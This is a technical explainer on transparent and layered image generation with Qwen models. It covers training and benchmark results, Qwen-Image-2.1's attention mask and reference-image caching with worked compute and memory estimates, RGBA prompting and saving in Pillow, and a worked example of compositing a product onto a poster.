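Few public datasets contain realistic layered images, and those that do often consist of simple graphic designs. Yin and colleagues therefore used Photoshop documents, which store a designer's layers separately. They removed layers with faults such as blurred faces, as well as layers that did not affect the final picture. Some documents had hundreds of layers, so they merged those that did not overlap. They used Qwen2.5-VL to describe each complete picture.

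A designer's layers also contain content that a photograph cannot show, such as the part of a background behind a product. But the layers reflect designers' habits. A designer may put a person and a chair on one layer because the two never need to be moved separately, and a model trained on such files will tend to do the same.

Training had three stages. For the first 500,000 steps, the model learned to generate single pictures from text, with and without transparency, to adapt to the new VAE. For the next 400,000, it learned to generate a complete picture and its layers together from text. In the last 400,000, it learned to decompose a given picture into layers.

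#### Test results

Yin and colleagues tested decomposition on Crello, a dataset of graphic designs. They measured the average colour error, weighted towards pixels that should be opaque, and the overlap between the predicted and correct alpha channels, where 1 is a perfect match. The test pairs the predicted layers with the correct ones in order. Since a design can have several reasonable decompositions, the test can also merge up to five neighbouring layers before scoring. The table shows results without merging, which is the strictest setting. The first two rows are pipelines that combine an object finder with the segmentation model Hi-SAM, and the last four add the main parts of Qwen-Image-Layered one by one.

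| System | Colour error (lower is better) | Alpha overlap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model and Hi-SAM | 0.120 | 0.560 |
| YOLO and Hi-SAM | 0.096 | 0.570 |
| LayerD | 0.071 | 0.752 |
| Qwen model without the three additions | 0.281 | 0.373 |
| With layer numbers | 0.189 | 0.584 |
| With layer numbers and the shared VAE | 0.165 | 0.650 |
| Complete, with three-stage training | 0.059 | 0.871 |

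The complete model scored best on both measures. Its lead over LayerD shrank when five merges were allowed, with a colour error of 0.036 against LayerD's 0.040 and an alpha overlap of 0.916 against 0.865. Some of the difference in the strict test therefore came from how the systems divided the image into layers.

The three-stage training accounted for a little under half of the total improvement on both measures, more than any other single change. Without it, the model decomposed images poorly, with more than twice LayerD's colour error even when it had the new layer numbers and the shared VAE.

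Crello scores reveal little about how well a model handles glass, smoke or hair, because the dataset's designs usually lack complicated semi-transparent layers. The team also fine-tuned the model on Crello's training set before the test, because the dataset differed so much from the team's Photoshop files. The scores therefore don't directly measure how well the downloadable model would split a holiday photograph into layers. Generated pictures are even harder to score, as *LayerD* points out, because they have no correct layers to compare with.

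In a separate test on AIM-500, the shared VAE reconstructed transparent images with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 38.8 decibels, compared with 36.9 for the FLUX version of AlphaVAE, and an LPIPS of 0.0123, compared with 0.0283. The images include fine hair and semi-transparent objects, but the test only measures whether the VAE can store and restore an existing alpha channel. It doesn't measure whether the diffusion transformer can generate the right one.

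For editing, the researchers showed examples instead of scores. Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, which had only a written instruction, had trouble moving and resizing objects and sometimes shifted the rest of the picture by a few pixels. With Qwen-Image-Layered, a person moved the layers by hand after the model had separated them. The comparison shows why a designer might want layers, but it is uneven because a person did the editing in only one case.

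### Research in 2026

By 2026, several groups were trying to handle more transparent-image tasks with one model. *OmniAlpha* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) combined five: generating a transparent image from text, removing an object, matting automatically, matting an object named in the instruction, and splitting an image into foreground and background. The model accepts and returns RGBA images through a four-channel VAE and uses layer numbers to distinguish the input and output images.

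After ordinary training, the team used reinforcement learning. A program compared the decoded layers with the correct ones over black and over white backgrounds. A separate reward measured only the soft edges of the foreground, because details such as strands of hair occupy too few pixels to have much effect on an average over the whole image, though viewers notice at once when they are missing. This stage reduced the colour error in layer decomposition by 9 per cent. In automatic matting, the total alpha error was 74 per cent lower than with conventional tools. The team left text-to-image generation out of the reinforcement stage because a prompt has no single correct picture.

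*LaDe* (2026) describes a model for graphic design that can generate layers from text, generate a flat picture when zero layers are requested, or split an existing flat picture into layers. *LimeCross* (2026) covers editing pictures that already consist of layers, and criticises earlier methods for treating the layers as the end product.

Four-channel VAEs turned out to reproduce images less accurately. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared OmniAlpha's VAE with the ordinary one from Qwen-Image-Edit on 295 pictures. The four-channel version had an LPIPS of 0.052, against 0.038 for the ordinary one, and a slightly larger colour error. Small lettering was visibly worse. Wang, Xu and colleagues were promoting a competing design, in which a frozen RGB decoder feeds an added alpha branch that cannot alter the decoder's colours. Still, the loss of quality matters for logos and product labels, which are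 among the most common uses for a transparent background.

The same researchers compared the older generators on the 402 prompts of the ALPHA test set. OmniAlpha had the best FID, at 72.7, and the highest score from a model trained to predict human preferences. LayerDiffuse matched the prompts most closely, and AlphaVAE scored highest for aesthetics. There was no clear winner in generation, despite the large gains in reconstruction since 2024. None of these measures compares the alpha channel with a correct answer, and Wang, Xu and colleagues say that good data and widely accepted benchmarks are still scarce. *OmniPSD* (2025) lists other datasets, such as MAGICK and MuLAn, as common choices for training and testing, but these had not become a shared standard either.

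### Separate models for separate steps

In August 2026, making a transparent logo with Qwen's downloadable models still required two of them. Qwen-Image could draw the logo only as an opaque picture, and Qwen-Image-Layered could then separate it from its background. The team had tuned Qwen-Image-Layered's released weights for splitting images into layers and warned that they performed poorly at generating layers directly from text.

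Changing a logo that was already transparent took more work. The user could place it on a plain colour, run an editing model, and extract the logo again. The old alpha channel still fitted if the edit only recoloured solid letters, but if it added smoke or a new outline, the user had to estimate a new alpha channel from the flat picture. OmniAlpha could read and write transparent images, but its five tasks did not include free-form editing by instruction.

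Making a transparent image from reference images took an extra step. A shop that wanted a transparent cut-out of a person wearing its jacket could use Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 to combine photographs of the two, then pass the result to Qwen-Image-Layered. The two models' transformers together take up about 80 gigabytes on disk. Any detail of the jacket that the first model got wrong would also be wrong in the cut-out, because the second model received only the combined image.

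## How Qwen-Image-2.1 processes ten reference images

Qwen-Image-2.1's diffusion transformer has 7 billion parameters in 32 layers. It processes the reference images and the instruction once, in the first denoising step, then stores the results and reuses them in all later steps. With ten references, this avoids most of the computation.

The "7B" in descriptions of the model refers only to the diffusion transformer, which generates the image. The text encoder is an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, according to Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1*, a guide to running the model. Together they have about 15 billion parameters and take up roughly 30 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The encoder runs only once per request, so the transformer affects the waiting time more.

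Qwen does not seem to have published a separate technical report for version 2.1. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), a benchmark paper from October, cites the same reference for versions 2.0 and 2.1. Qwen's short description of the new model explains how the attention works, but readers mostly have to calculate the effects on speed, memory and picture quality or infer them by comparison with other models.

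### One stream of layers

The original Qwen-Image had 60 "dual-stream" blocks, according to Modular's *pipelines.architectures.qwen image*, the documentation for a software library that runs the model. Each block used separate weights for text and image tokens, which interacted only in the attention operation.

Qwen-Image-2.1 has single-stream layers, which process text and image tokens with the same weights. Each layer uses one set of matrices to compute the queries, keys and values for all the tokens, runs attention over them, and then applies the same feed-forward network to each token. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* refers to a "unified stream" of text and image tokens, so this part of the design may have come from version 2.0.

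Sharing the weights reduces the model's size more than its computation per token. In the older 20-billion-parameter model, image tokens never passed through the text weights, so each used at most about 10 billion parameters, compared with up to 7 billion in Qwen-Image-2.1. The transformer's weights take up about a third as much memory as before, but the computation per image token may have fallen by less than a third. With ten references, the number of tokens matters far more than the computation per token.

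### Which tokens can attend to which

In Qwen's earlier editors, every token could attend to every other. Qwen-Image-2.1 restricts this with an attention mask that Qwen calls mixed-granularity attention, which treats text one token at a time and each image as a single unit.

A text token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as in an ordinary language model. The patches of an image have no such order, and the model may need information from the right sleeve to process a patch of the left sleeve. The mask therefore treats all the tokens of an image as one chunk, within which they can all attend to each other.

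The usual way to write such a rule is to number the chunks in sequence, counting every text token as a chunk of its own and every image as a single chunk. If *c*(*i*) is the number of the chunk that contains token *i*, then

token *i* may attend to token *j* only if *c*(*j*) ≤ *c*(*i*)

For all other pairs, the program sets the attention weight to 0. The table shows how the rule applies to a request with two references, assuming that the references come first, the instruction second and the new picture last.

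| Tokens | Can attend to |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a jacket | The jacket photograph |
| Photograph of a street | Both photographs |
| Fifth token of the instruction | Both photographs and the first five tokens of the instruction |
| New picture | Both photographs, the whole instruction and the new picture |

The new picture can draw on everything before it, but none of that earlier material can draw on the new picture. The order of the references can also affect the result, because each one can attend only to itself and the references before it. The street photograph can therefore attend to the jacket photograph, but not the reverse. With ten references, the first can attend only to itself, and the last can attend to all ten.

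### Why the model can reuse its work

When a language model writes text, each new word needs the keys and values of all the earlier words. These don't change once computed, so the model stores them in a KV cache. In an image model, the noisy picture changes at every denoising step, so reusing the reference images' keys and values gives exactly the same result as recomputing them only if neither the noisy picture nor the step number affects them.

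The mask prevents the noisy picture from influencing the references. At the first layer, a reference's keys and values depend only on its own latent, which is the same at every step. Attention then mixes in information from that reference and from earlier tokens, which are also fixed. The input to the second layer is therefore the same at every step, and the same reasoning applies to each of the 32 layers in turn.

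The step number needs separate treatment. A diffusion transformer's layers usually adjust every token by amounts computed from the noise level *t*. In Qwen-Image-2.0, the adjustment consists of multiplying a token's numbers *h* by a factor α:

*h*′ = α*h*

If Qwen-Image-2.1 recomputed α for the reference tokens at each step, their keys and values would change even with the mask in place. To make reuse exact, the model has to keep the adjustment for the references and the instruction the same at every step, both in training and in use. The adjustment for *t* = 0 would be a natural choice, because the references contain no noise.

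Computing the references only once is consistent with a constant adjustment, but a program could also reuse slightly outdated values despite the small error this introduces. Anyone with the weights can check by running two denoising steps without the cache and comparing the references' keys. A difference larger than rounding error would mean the cache is an approximation.

Earlier methods used the same principle. EasyControl, for example, used a mask to change which tokens depend on which, so that it could reuse the keys and values of its reference images. *REFADAPT-DIT* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes EasyControl as one of the methods closest to its own. The paper's method speeds up models that lack such a mask.

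### What fixed references give up

When attention runs in both directions, the references' tokens can take in information from the picture being generated. Suppose the early denoising steps establish that a person is seen from the side. The jacket photograph's tokens can then take in this information, and their keys and values in later layers may emphasise the side seam. Qwen-Image-2.1 instead reuses the same stored keys and values for the references at every step. Only the new picture's queries can change, which lets it draw on different parts of the jacket at different steps.

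Tang and colleagues measured how much the references' tokens change from one step to the next in Qwen Image Edit, which has attention in both directions. The references' keys typically changed 0.43 times as much as those of the new picture, and their values 0.38 times as much. The difference was clearest in the early and middle layers, and became smaller or reversed in the deeper ones. The references in the older editor were therefore far from constant, but these measurements don't show whether the changes improved the pictures. Comparing the same model trained with and without the mask would settle the question, but Qwen has not published such a comparison.

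The mask also limits how the references and the instruction can influence each other. If the references come first, they cannot attend to the instruction, so the model represents the patches of a portrait the same way whether the user wants the face or only the hat. The model can then select the relevant parts only in the tokens of the new picture, which attend to both the instruction and the references. If the instruction came first, the references could attend to it, but its tokens could not attend to the reference latents. This would probably matter little, because Qwen3-VL has already processed the words and the pictures together.

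Because the references come first, their keys and values would be the same for any instruction. A shop that wants twenty advertisements from the same ten photographs could therefore process the photographs once, if the software keeps the cache between requests and leaves the photographs in the same order.

### Ten references over 40 steps

The comparison below assumes a request with ten references and one output of 4,096 tokens each, plus 200 tokens of text. In Qwen-Image-2.0, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 4,096 latent positions. Version 2.1 may compress images differently. Unsloth recommends dimensions divisible by 32, which would be consistent with tokens that each cover 32 by 32 pixels. In that case, 4,096 tokens would cover an image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. The comparison is the same at either compression level, as long as the references and the output have equal numbers of tokens.

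The whole sequence has 45,256 tokens, of which the references make up about 90 per cent. Without the cache, all of them pass through the transformer at each of the 40 steps:

40 × 45,256 = 1,810,240 token passes

With the cache, the full sequence passes through only in the first step. The remaining 39 steps process the new picture alone:

45,256 + 39 × 4,096 = 205,000 token passes

This is about 8.8 times fewer. The saving is smaller with fewer references, because the new picture then accounts for more of the work. It is also smaller with fewer steps, because the cache is reused fewer times. The last column of the table is for 8 steps, the number the Turbo version uses.

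| References | Token passes without cache, 40 steps | With cache, 40 steps | Reduction, 40 steps | Reduction, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 171,840 | 164,040 | 1.05 times | 1.04 times |
| 1 | 335,680 | 168,136 | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 663,360 | 176,328 | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 10 | 1,810,240 | 205,000 | 8.8 times | 4.9 times |

With the cache, going from no references to ten adds 25 per cent to the token passes. Attention computation grows much more, because every step still compares the new picture's queries with the keys of all ten references. If a mask limits each reference to attending to itself and the earlier ones, the 40 steps involve about 8.3 billion query–key pairs per layer, compared with 0.7 billion for a request without references. Without either the cache or the mask, the total for ten references would be 82 billion.

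Counting both token passes and attention, the cache reduces the arithmetic for ten references by a roughly estimated factor of nine, but a request with ten references still takes an estimated two to three times as much arithmetic as one with none. These estimates assume two operations per parameter for each token pass, and layers that represent each token with 3,072 to 4,096 numbers.

#### One pass per step

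These counts assume that the transformer runs once per step, but many image models run it twice. In classifier-free guidance, the program makes one prediction *v*₁ with the user's instruction and another, *v*₀, with an empty or negative one. It then exaggerates the difference by a factor *s*:

*v* = *v*₀ + *s*(*v*₁ − *v*₀)

This usually makes the picture follow the instruction more closely. Qwen set *s* to 4 in its sample code for Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, so 40 steps required 80 passes through the transformer. When *s* is 1, *v*₀ cancels out and the program can skip the second pass. According to *UniEvo-VL* (2026), a paper on training image models with their own feedback, the official pipeline for Qwen-Image-2.1 works without guidance. Unsloth recommends setting *s* to 1 when running the model with the diffusers library.

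Dropping guidance halves the number of passes, with or without a cache. The difference in waiting time between Edit-2509 and Qwen-Image-2.1 therefore reflects the combined effect of fewer passes, a different transformer and the cache.

### The memory that the cache needs

The cache saves computation by taking up memory. It holds one key and one value for each stored token in every layer, so its size is

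tokens × layers × 2 × key–value width × bytes per number

The key–value width is how many numbers each key or value contains across all of a layer's attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. According to Modular, the original Qwen-Image had 24 heads with 128 numbers each, for a width of 3,072. The layers of version 2.1 could be wider. Its 7 billion parameters, divided among 32 layers, come to about 219 million per layer. A standard transformer layer of width *d* has roughly 12*d*² parameters, so *d* would be a little over 4,000.

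Some models reduce the key–value width by letting several query heads share the same keys and values, so the table includes a width of 1,024. It shows the cache size for the ten references and the instruction, 41,160 tokens in total, at two bytes per number.

| Key–value width | Cache for ten references | Cache per reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 5.4 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 3,072 | 16.2 GB | 1.6 GB |
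| 4,096 | 21.6 GB | 2.1 GB |

At either of the larger widths, the cache is larger than the transformer's 14 gigabytes of weights. If the references were 2,048 pixels on a side and each token covered 16 by 16 pixels, the cache would be four times as large, or 65 to 86 gigabytes at these widths. Almost any single graphics card would then need smaller references. Storing the cache at one byte per number would halve its size but lose some precision.

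Qwen's design probably doesn't use less memory than the same transformer running without a cache, although Qwen says that it lowers memory use. The uncached program needs temporary space for all 45,256 tokens, but it can reuse that space from one layer to the next, so a few gigabytes may be enough. The cached program has to keep the keys and values of all 32 layers until the picture is finished, which takes 16 gigabytes or more. It needs less temporary space after the first step, but this saving probably doesn't make up for the size of the cache.

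The claim is more plausible when Qwen-Image-2.1 is compared with Qwen's earlier open editors. Their transformer alone took up 40 gigabytes, while Qwen-Image-2.1's transformer and the largest cache in the table take up about 36 gigabytes together. The program can also process the references one after another, because the mask keeps earlier references from depending on later ones. This would reduce the temporary space needed in the first step, but not the size of the finished cache.

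Published memory requirements for Qwen-Image-2.1 may not include the cache for reference images. Unsloth estimates that a compressed version can run in 11 gigabytes of graphics memory, but its application initially offered the model only for text-to-image generation, which doesn't need this cache.

### Measured speedups in other models

Qwen does not appear to have published timings of Qwen-Image-2.1 with and without the cache. Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reports that the model can produce an image in less than 30 seconds on hardware such as Nvidia's RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020. This general figure does not show how much time the cache saves.

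Tang and colleagues provide the closest measurements, using an 8-step version of Qwen Image Edit. Because this model's attention runs in both directions, the references' keys and values change at every step, so reusing them always introduces some error. Their method, RefAdapt-DiT, is designed to reuse old values only where the error will have little effect on the new picture, and it requires no further training.

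An outdated reference causes little error if the new picture hardly attends to it. In the full 40-step version of the model, an average of about 15 per cent of the new picture's attention went to the references, but this share varied between layers and steps. The researchers replaced the references' keys and values with older ones and measured how much the output of the attention operation changed. The size of the change in the references predicted this error fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Multiplying it by the references' share of attention raised the correlation to 0.91.

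The program can't use this product directly, because finding out how much the references have changed would require the very computation that it is trying to avoid. It therefore calculates a substitute score for each attention head:

*g* = *D* × *M*

*D* is the relative change in the new picture's queries since the last step, and *M* is the share of attention the references received in that step. The program goes through the layers in order, reusing the stored references until the average score reaches a set threshold, then recomputes the references in the layers after that point. It also refreshes all of them after a fixed number of steps so errors can't build up indefinitely.

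The test used 100 cases from MultiBanana, a benchmark for editing with several references, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels on one Nvidia H20 graphics processor. The total score gives triple weight to instruction following and to consistency with the references. The score in the last row is calculated from the individual results using the benchmark's formula. TaylorSeer, the fastest of the older methods in the comparison, uses earlier steps to predict the results of some of the transformer's calculations.

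| Method | Time per picture | Speedup | MultiBanana score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full computation | 60.4 s | 1.00 | 14.5 |
| TaylorSeer | 37.6 s | 1.61 | 15.6 |
| RefAdapt-DiT | 23.4 s | 2.58 | 14.4 |
| RefAdapt-DiT with reduced resolution | 17.0 s | 3.54 | 12.3 |

RefAdapt-DiT alone made the model 2.58 times as fast and changed the score by only 0.1 points. That difference is too small to mean much, especially since TaylorSeer's approximation scored a full point higher than the exact computation. The paper's headline speedup of 3.54 also relied on reduced resolution, which left the rating for visual quality almost unchanged but lowered the rating for consistency with the references from 1.74 to 1.18. A shop that needs its own jacket in the picture may therefore get a good-looking image of a slightly different jacket.

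The speedup of 2.58 falls between 2.4 and 2.9, the range that the token counts predict for an exact cache with two or three references over 8 steps. A large speedup is therefore realistic in practice, even though the two models differ. It should be larger with ten references, but how much larger depends on how long the program takes to read a cache of many gigabytes at every step.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Sol-H3*, a paper from Nvidia, how much software can affect a model's speed. They accelerated MiniMax-H3, an open video model with 33 billion parameters. In one profile, attention took 341 milliseconds per denoising step, and rearranging data and moving it between processors took another 94. Their first attempt to reduce this work by combining some of the transfers made the program 4.7 per cent slower, because it copied the data twice before sending it. A version that wrote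 the data directly to its destination avoided the copies and produced identical output.

Li and colleagues also insist on separating speedups that preserve the output from those that change how the model generates it. On a single Nvidia GB200 processor, they produced a five-second video 22.2 times as fast as the standard software. But they had replaced 49 full-resolution steps with four at half the width and height and three at full resolution, with a second model for the last three, so the video differs from the one the original program would have made.

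If Qwen-Image-2.1 gives its references a constant adjustment for noise, its cache changes the output only through rounding, and users can leave it on without losing quality. RefAdapt-DiT changes the output slightly, so users need to check the pictures again for each new use. The Turbo version cuts 40 steps to 8, which changes the picture, but the cache can still be exact within those 8 steps. In the example with ten references, Turbo with the cache needs 73,928 token passes, about 1/24 as many as 40 steps without the cache.

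## How Qwen-Image-2.1 makes and edits transparent images

Qwen-Image-2.1 uses the same weights to generate ordinary and RGBA pictures, and the wording of the prompt determines which it returns. Making a transparent logo with Qwen's downloadable models used to take two models, one to draw the logo and another to separate it from its background. According to Cornelißen, the model card lists three abilities involving transparency: generating RGBA images directly, editing transparent layers, and cutting subjects out of photographs.

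Using one model also shortens the process of turning several reference images into a cut-out. In the older method, the second model received only the flat picture from the first. Qwen-Image-2.1 could in principle use the original photographs, for example of a jacket and a person, while generating colour and opacity together. However, the model card presents transparency and the use of up to ten references as separate features, so a request that combines them needs more careful checking.

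### How a prompt can control opacity

Qwen does not appear to have published how many channels version 2.1's VAE has or what transparent images it trained the model on. The closest published design is Qwen-Image-Layered, whose VAE encodes ordinary and transparent images as the same kind of latent. To teach that model transparency, Yin and colleagues first trained it to generate both kinds of image from text.

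A model built this way doesn't need separate modes for ordinary and transparent images, because an ordinary image is an RGBA image with an alpha of 1 everywhere. During training, captions for street scenes are paired with latents of fully opaque images, while captions for stickers and cut-outs are paired with latents of mostly transparent ones. The diffusion transformer learns to associate words with opacity the same way it learns to associate "green" with a colour.

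Requesting transparency in a prompt is less reliable than setting a switch. Suppose 50,000 training captions contain the phrase "transparent background", but 2,000 of the pictures are flattened copies with a checkerboard painted where the transparency should be. A model that reproduced its training data would paint a checkerboard for about 4 per cent of such requests. Developers can reduce the problem by removing the flattened copies or rewriting their captions, but Qwen has not described how it handled them.

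Qwen could also have kept an ordinary three-channel decoder and added a separate branch for alpha, as one of the 2026 research designs does. This would protect the colours of opaque pictures, whereas four-channel VAEs have tended to lose some fine detail. If the downloadable VAE's encoder accepts four channels in its first layer and its decoder returns four from its last, Qwen used the four-channel design. The training data can't be determined from the weights.

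If the model encodes colour and opacity in the same latent, a transparent image uses as many tokens as an opaque one of the same size and should take about as long to generate.

### Asking for transparency and saving it

Unsloth's download page for the compressed model has a quick-start section on generating RGBA (transparent) images, separate from those on text-to-image generation and editing. Qwen's page for the Turbo version includes transparent images in its showcase but has no separate quick-start instructions for them. The basic code loads the model with the diffusers library, passes it a prompt and takes the first picture from the result. This is consistent with a model that needs a different prompt, rather than different code, to produce transparency.

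A prompt for a transparent image in Qwen-Image-2.1 has to mention the background, as in "a red paper lantern with a gold tassel, isolated on a fully transparent background". IT之家's *OpenAI旗下GPT-Image-2模型现支持生成透明背景图像* (2026) reports that developers using OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 instead set the parameter background=transparent, and that OpenAI advises against describing the background in the prompt.

Contradictory wording makes a request harder to follow. For example, "A lantern on a wooden table, transparent background" leaves it unclear whether the table should appear. A prompt enhancer can create the same contradiction by adding a setting and lighting to a short request, so it helps to read the rewritten prompt before generating the picture.

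Adding "checkerboard" to the negative prompt has no effect in the standard diffusers setup because it runs without guidance. Unsloth lists a guidance value of 6 for stable-diffusion.cpp, another program that runs the model. At that value, a negative prompt does affect the image, but nobody seems to have measured whether it prevents painted checkerboards.

In Python, diffusers normally returns pictures as objects of the Pillow image library, and three lines are enough to check and save one:

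```
print(image.mode)
print(image.getchannel("A").getextrema())
image.save("lantern.png")
```

The first line should print "RGBA". If it prints "RGB", the picture has no alpha channel and the second line will stop with an error. Otherwise, the second line prints the lowest and highest alpha values on a scale from 0 to 255. A solid lantern on an empty background should give (0, 255). A result of (255, 255) means every pixel is opaque, even if a checkerboard behind the lantern makes the background look transparent.

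PNG and WebP files can store the alpha channel, but JPEG files cannot, so Pillow raises an error if you try to save an RGBA picture as a JPEG. A common workaround is to convert the picture to RGB first, which avoids the error but deletes the alpha channel. The invisible pixels then show whatever colour the file stored for them, which may be black, white or a smear of the lantern's red.

People who run a compressed version also need to download the right VAE, because a decoder with only three output channels can't produce transparency.

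### Five tasks

The table gives an illustrative instruction for each main use of transparency. The last task uses the model's multi-reference editing or ordinary design software.

| Task | Input | Instruction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate several elements | Text only | "Six sushi stickers in two rows, well spaced, on a transparent background" | One RGBA image |
| Edit a transparent image | RGBA logo | "Make the fox blue. Keep the background transparent" | RGBA logo |
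| Change text | RGBA banner | "Replace 'Summer Sale' with 'Winter Sale'. Change nothing else" | RGBA banner |
| Extract a subject | Photograph | "Extract the jacket onto a transparent background" | RGBA cut-out |
| Reuse the subject | RGBA cut-out and a new scene | "Hang the jacket on the hook in the second picture" | Ordinary picture |

The six stickers come in one file, but software can separate them if they don't touch. It finds each group of neighbouring pixels with an alpha above 0 and crops it. A faint shadow running from one sticker to the next would join them into one group, so it helps to ask for wide spacing and no shadows. The software can also ignore pixels with an alpha below a threshold such as 0.05.

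To edit the fox logo, the software has to keep the alpha channel when it opens the file, which Qwen's first editing example does not do. The text encoder, Qwen3-VL, was developed for ordinary pictures, so the software probably also has to put the logo on a plain colour before the encoder can process it. Qwen3-VL could not distinguish a white logo from a white background, even if the VAE latent preserved the logo's outline. In that case, naming the parts of the logo in the instruction may help.

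Recolouring the fox should leave its alpha channel unchanged. To check this, a user can subtract the old alpha channel from the new one. Any large difference shows that the model has moved or reshaped the fox. If the instruction adds smoke or a hat, the alpha channel has to change where they appear, but the difference should be close to 0 elsewhere.

Changing "Summer" to "Winter" in the same style can change opacity as well as colour. If the word stands alone, pixels that only the old letters covered have to become transparent. If it is printed on a ribbon, those pixels have to stay opaque and take on the ribbon's colour. The alpha channel alone doesn't distinguish the letters from the ribbon, so the model has to infer the difference from the picture. The VAE may also blur small letters, even when the transformer gets the spelling right.

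When Qwen-Image-2.1 extracts a jacket from a photograph, it generates the jacket again, so it can change a button or a letter on the label. A matting program normally leaves the colours of opaque pixels alone, so it preserves details such as the stitching. Generating the jacket again could also remove green light reflected from a nearby wall or fill in a sleeve hidden behind a chair, which simple cutting cannot do. The filled-in sleeve would be a guess, which may be acceptable in a mood board but not in a catalogue.

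For local changes, the model also accepts a circle, a brush mark or a separate mask, according to Cornelißen. These marks might also help to extract one jacket from a photograph with several similar ones, although the card lists them for a different purpose. Unsloth's application offered none of these features at release, so extracting a subject required other software.

### One transparent image or a stack of layers

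Qwen-Image-2.1's transparent output is one RGBA image, whereas Qwen-Image-Layered returns a stack of layers.

Merging a stack into one image is easy. If a pixel in the front layer has the opacity α₁ and colour *F*₁, and the one behind it has α₂ and *F*₂, the merged pixel has

α = α₁ + (1 − α₁)α₂

*F* = [α₁*F*₁ + (1 − α₁)α₂*F*₂] / α

If the red glass from earlier, with the colour (200, 40, 40) and an opacity of 0.25, is in front of a black shadow with an opacity of 0.4, the merged pixel has the colour (91, 18, 18) and an opacity of 0.55. This pixel looks right on any background. But a designer can't then lighten the shadow without also changing the glass, because many other pairs of layers would give the same merged pixel.

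A single RGBA image is enough for a sticker, a logo or a product that will stay in one piece, but a poster whose parts the designer still wants to rearrange needs several layers. With Qwen-Image-2.1, the user could generate or extract each element in a separate request, but separate requests don't ensure that the elements match in size, lighting and perspective. Qwen-Image-Layered processes all its layers together, but four layers and their input have five times as many image tokens as a single RGBA output of the same size.

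### From a photograph to a poster

Suppose a shop has a photograph of an amber glass bottle on a white table and wants to put the bottle on a poster. The photograph measures 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, and the poster will measure 1,696 by 2,528. Unsloth lists both among the model's native sizes. The shop would need a commercial licence from Qwen.

The first request contains the photograph and the instruction "Extract the amber bottle with its cap and label onto a transparent background. Leave out the table and the shadow." After checking the alpha values, the designer compares the label with the photograph at full size. If the model has changed a letter, running the request again with a different random seed may correct it. The designer could also copy the label from the photograph if the bottle has not moved or changed shape.

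The glass needs a separate check. Imagine a pixel near the bottle's edge with a true colour of (120, 70, 20) and an opacity of 0.6. On the white table, the camera recorded it as (174, 144, 114), a dull beige. The poster has an orange wall with the colour (230, 120, 40), so the correct result there is

0.6 × (120, 70, 20) + 0.4 × (230, 120, 40) = (164, 90, 28)

If the model extracts the pixel as opaque beige, it stays (174, 144, 114) in front of the orange wall, and the glass looks milky. Placing the cut-out over black and then over orange quickly reveals this error, because a transparent edge would change colour with the background.

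A second request generates the poster's background as an ordinary picture: an orange wall above a stone shelf, with space in the middle. The designer shrinks the square cut-out to 1,536 pixels on a side and places it 80 pixels from the left edge of the poster, which centres it horizontally. In Pillow, with the poster also in RGBA mode, the command is

```
poster.alpha_composite(bottle, dest=(80, 700))
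```

Here 700 is the distance in pixels from the top. The command applies the compositing formula to every pixel. The similar command "paste" ignores the opacity unless the designer also supplies the alpha channel as a mask. Without that mask, it can leave a visible square around the bottle.

The bottle now appears to float because the extraction left out its shadow. In the photograph, the shadow lowered the table's brightness from 240 to 168, the same as a layer of black with an opacity of 1 − 168/240 = 0.3. The designer can draw a soft black shape with that opacity under the bottle, which darkens a shelf colour of (180, 170, 160) to (126, 119, 112). If the shadow is on a separate layer, the designer can adjust its direction to match the light on the wall.

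The designer can also give Qwen-Image-2.1 the cut-out and the background as two reference images and ask it to put the bottle on the shelf. The model can then add a shadow, orange reflections in the glass and matching light. But it also redraws the label a second time and could make new mistakes. Design software only scales the approved label, so it is safer for a product advertisement. The headline is also easier to correct later if the designer adds it as ordinary text.

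### Press coverage and missing tests

News sites differed in how much attention they gave transparency. The German technology site heise online (2026) put it in its headline on 22 September, calling Qwen-Image-2.1 a new Alibaba image model "mit Transparenzfeature" (with a transparency feature). Its summary also mentioned local image editing and reference images. The French site Developpez.com also mentioned native transparency in the headline of *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images*, along with the model's small size and change of licence.

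TechNode mentioned transparency in one sentence, alongside local edits and the use of up to ten reference images. Martindale's headline was about the model's size and its results against Google, OpenAI and Meta. Cornelißen gave the clearest explanation of the practical benefit, which is that users no longer have to cut out the subject afterwards. TechNode and Cornelißen both relied on Qwen's own account, so their agreement about native transparency is weak evidence of its quality.

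As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a measured test of the model's alpha channel or systematically collected user findings on hair edges, glass, shadows or painted checkerboards. Qwen's showcase pictures show that good results are possible, but not how often ordinary users get them.

The checkerboard problem would be the easiest to measure. A tester could request 100 varied images of a solid object on a transparent background and count those with no fully transparent pixels. Even if all 100 succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A designer who makes a few logos could tolerate that rate, but a shop that automatically processes 10,000 product photographs might get about 300 faulty files.

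For extraction, researchers could use matting datasets such as AIM-500, which supply the correct alpha channel. They would have to measure the edges separately from the rest of the picture. If the model shifts a straight, hard edge 1,000 pixels long by one pixel, the average alpha error over a 2,048 by 2,048 pixel picture is only about 0.0002, which looks excellent. Within a strip 10 pixels wide along the edge, the average error is 0.1, which is large enough to show.

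Some faults in the edges come from the software that saves the picture. A program may store colours already multiplied by their opacity, but PNG files require the unmultiplied colours. A half-covered pixel of brown hair, (80, 50, 30), would then be saved as (40, 25, 15). Over white it appears as (148, 140, 135) instead of (168, 153, 143), which gives the hair a dark fringe. A tester who sees this fringe around every object should check the saving code before attributing it to the model.

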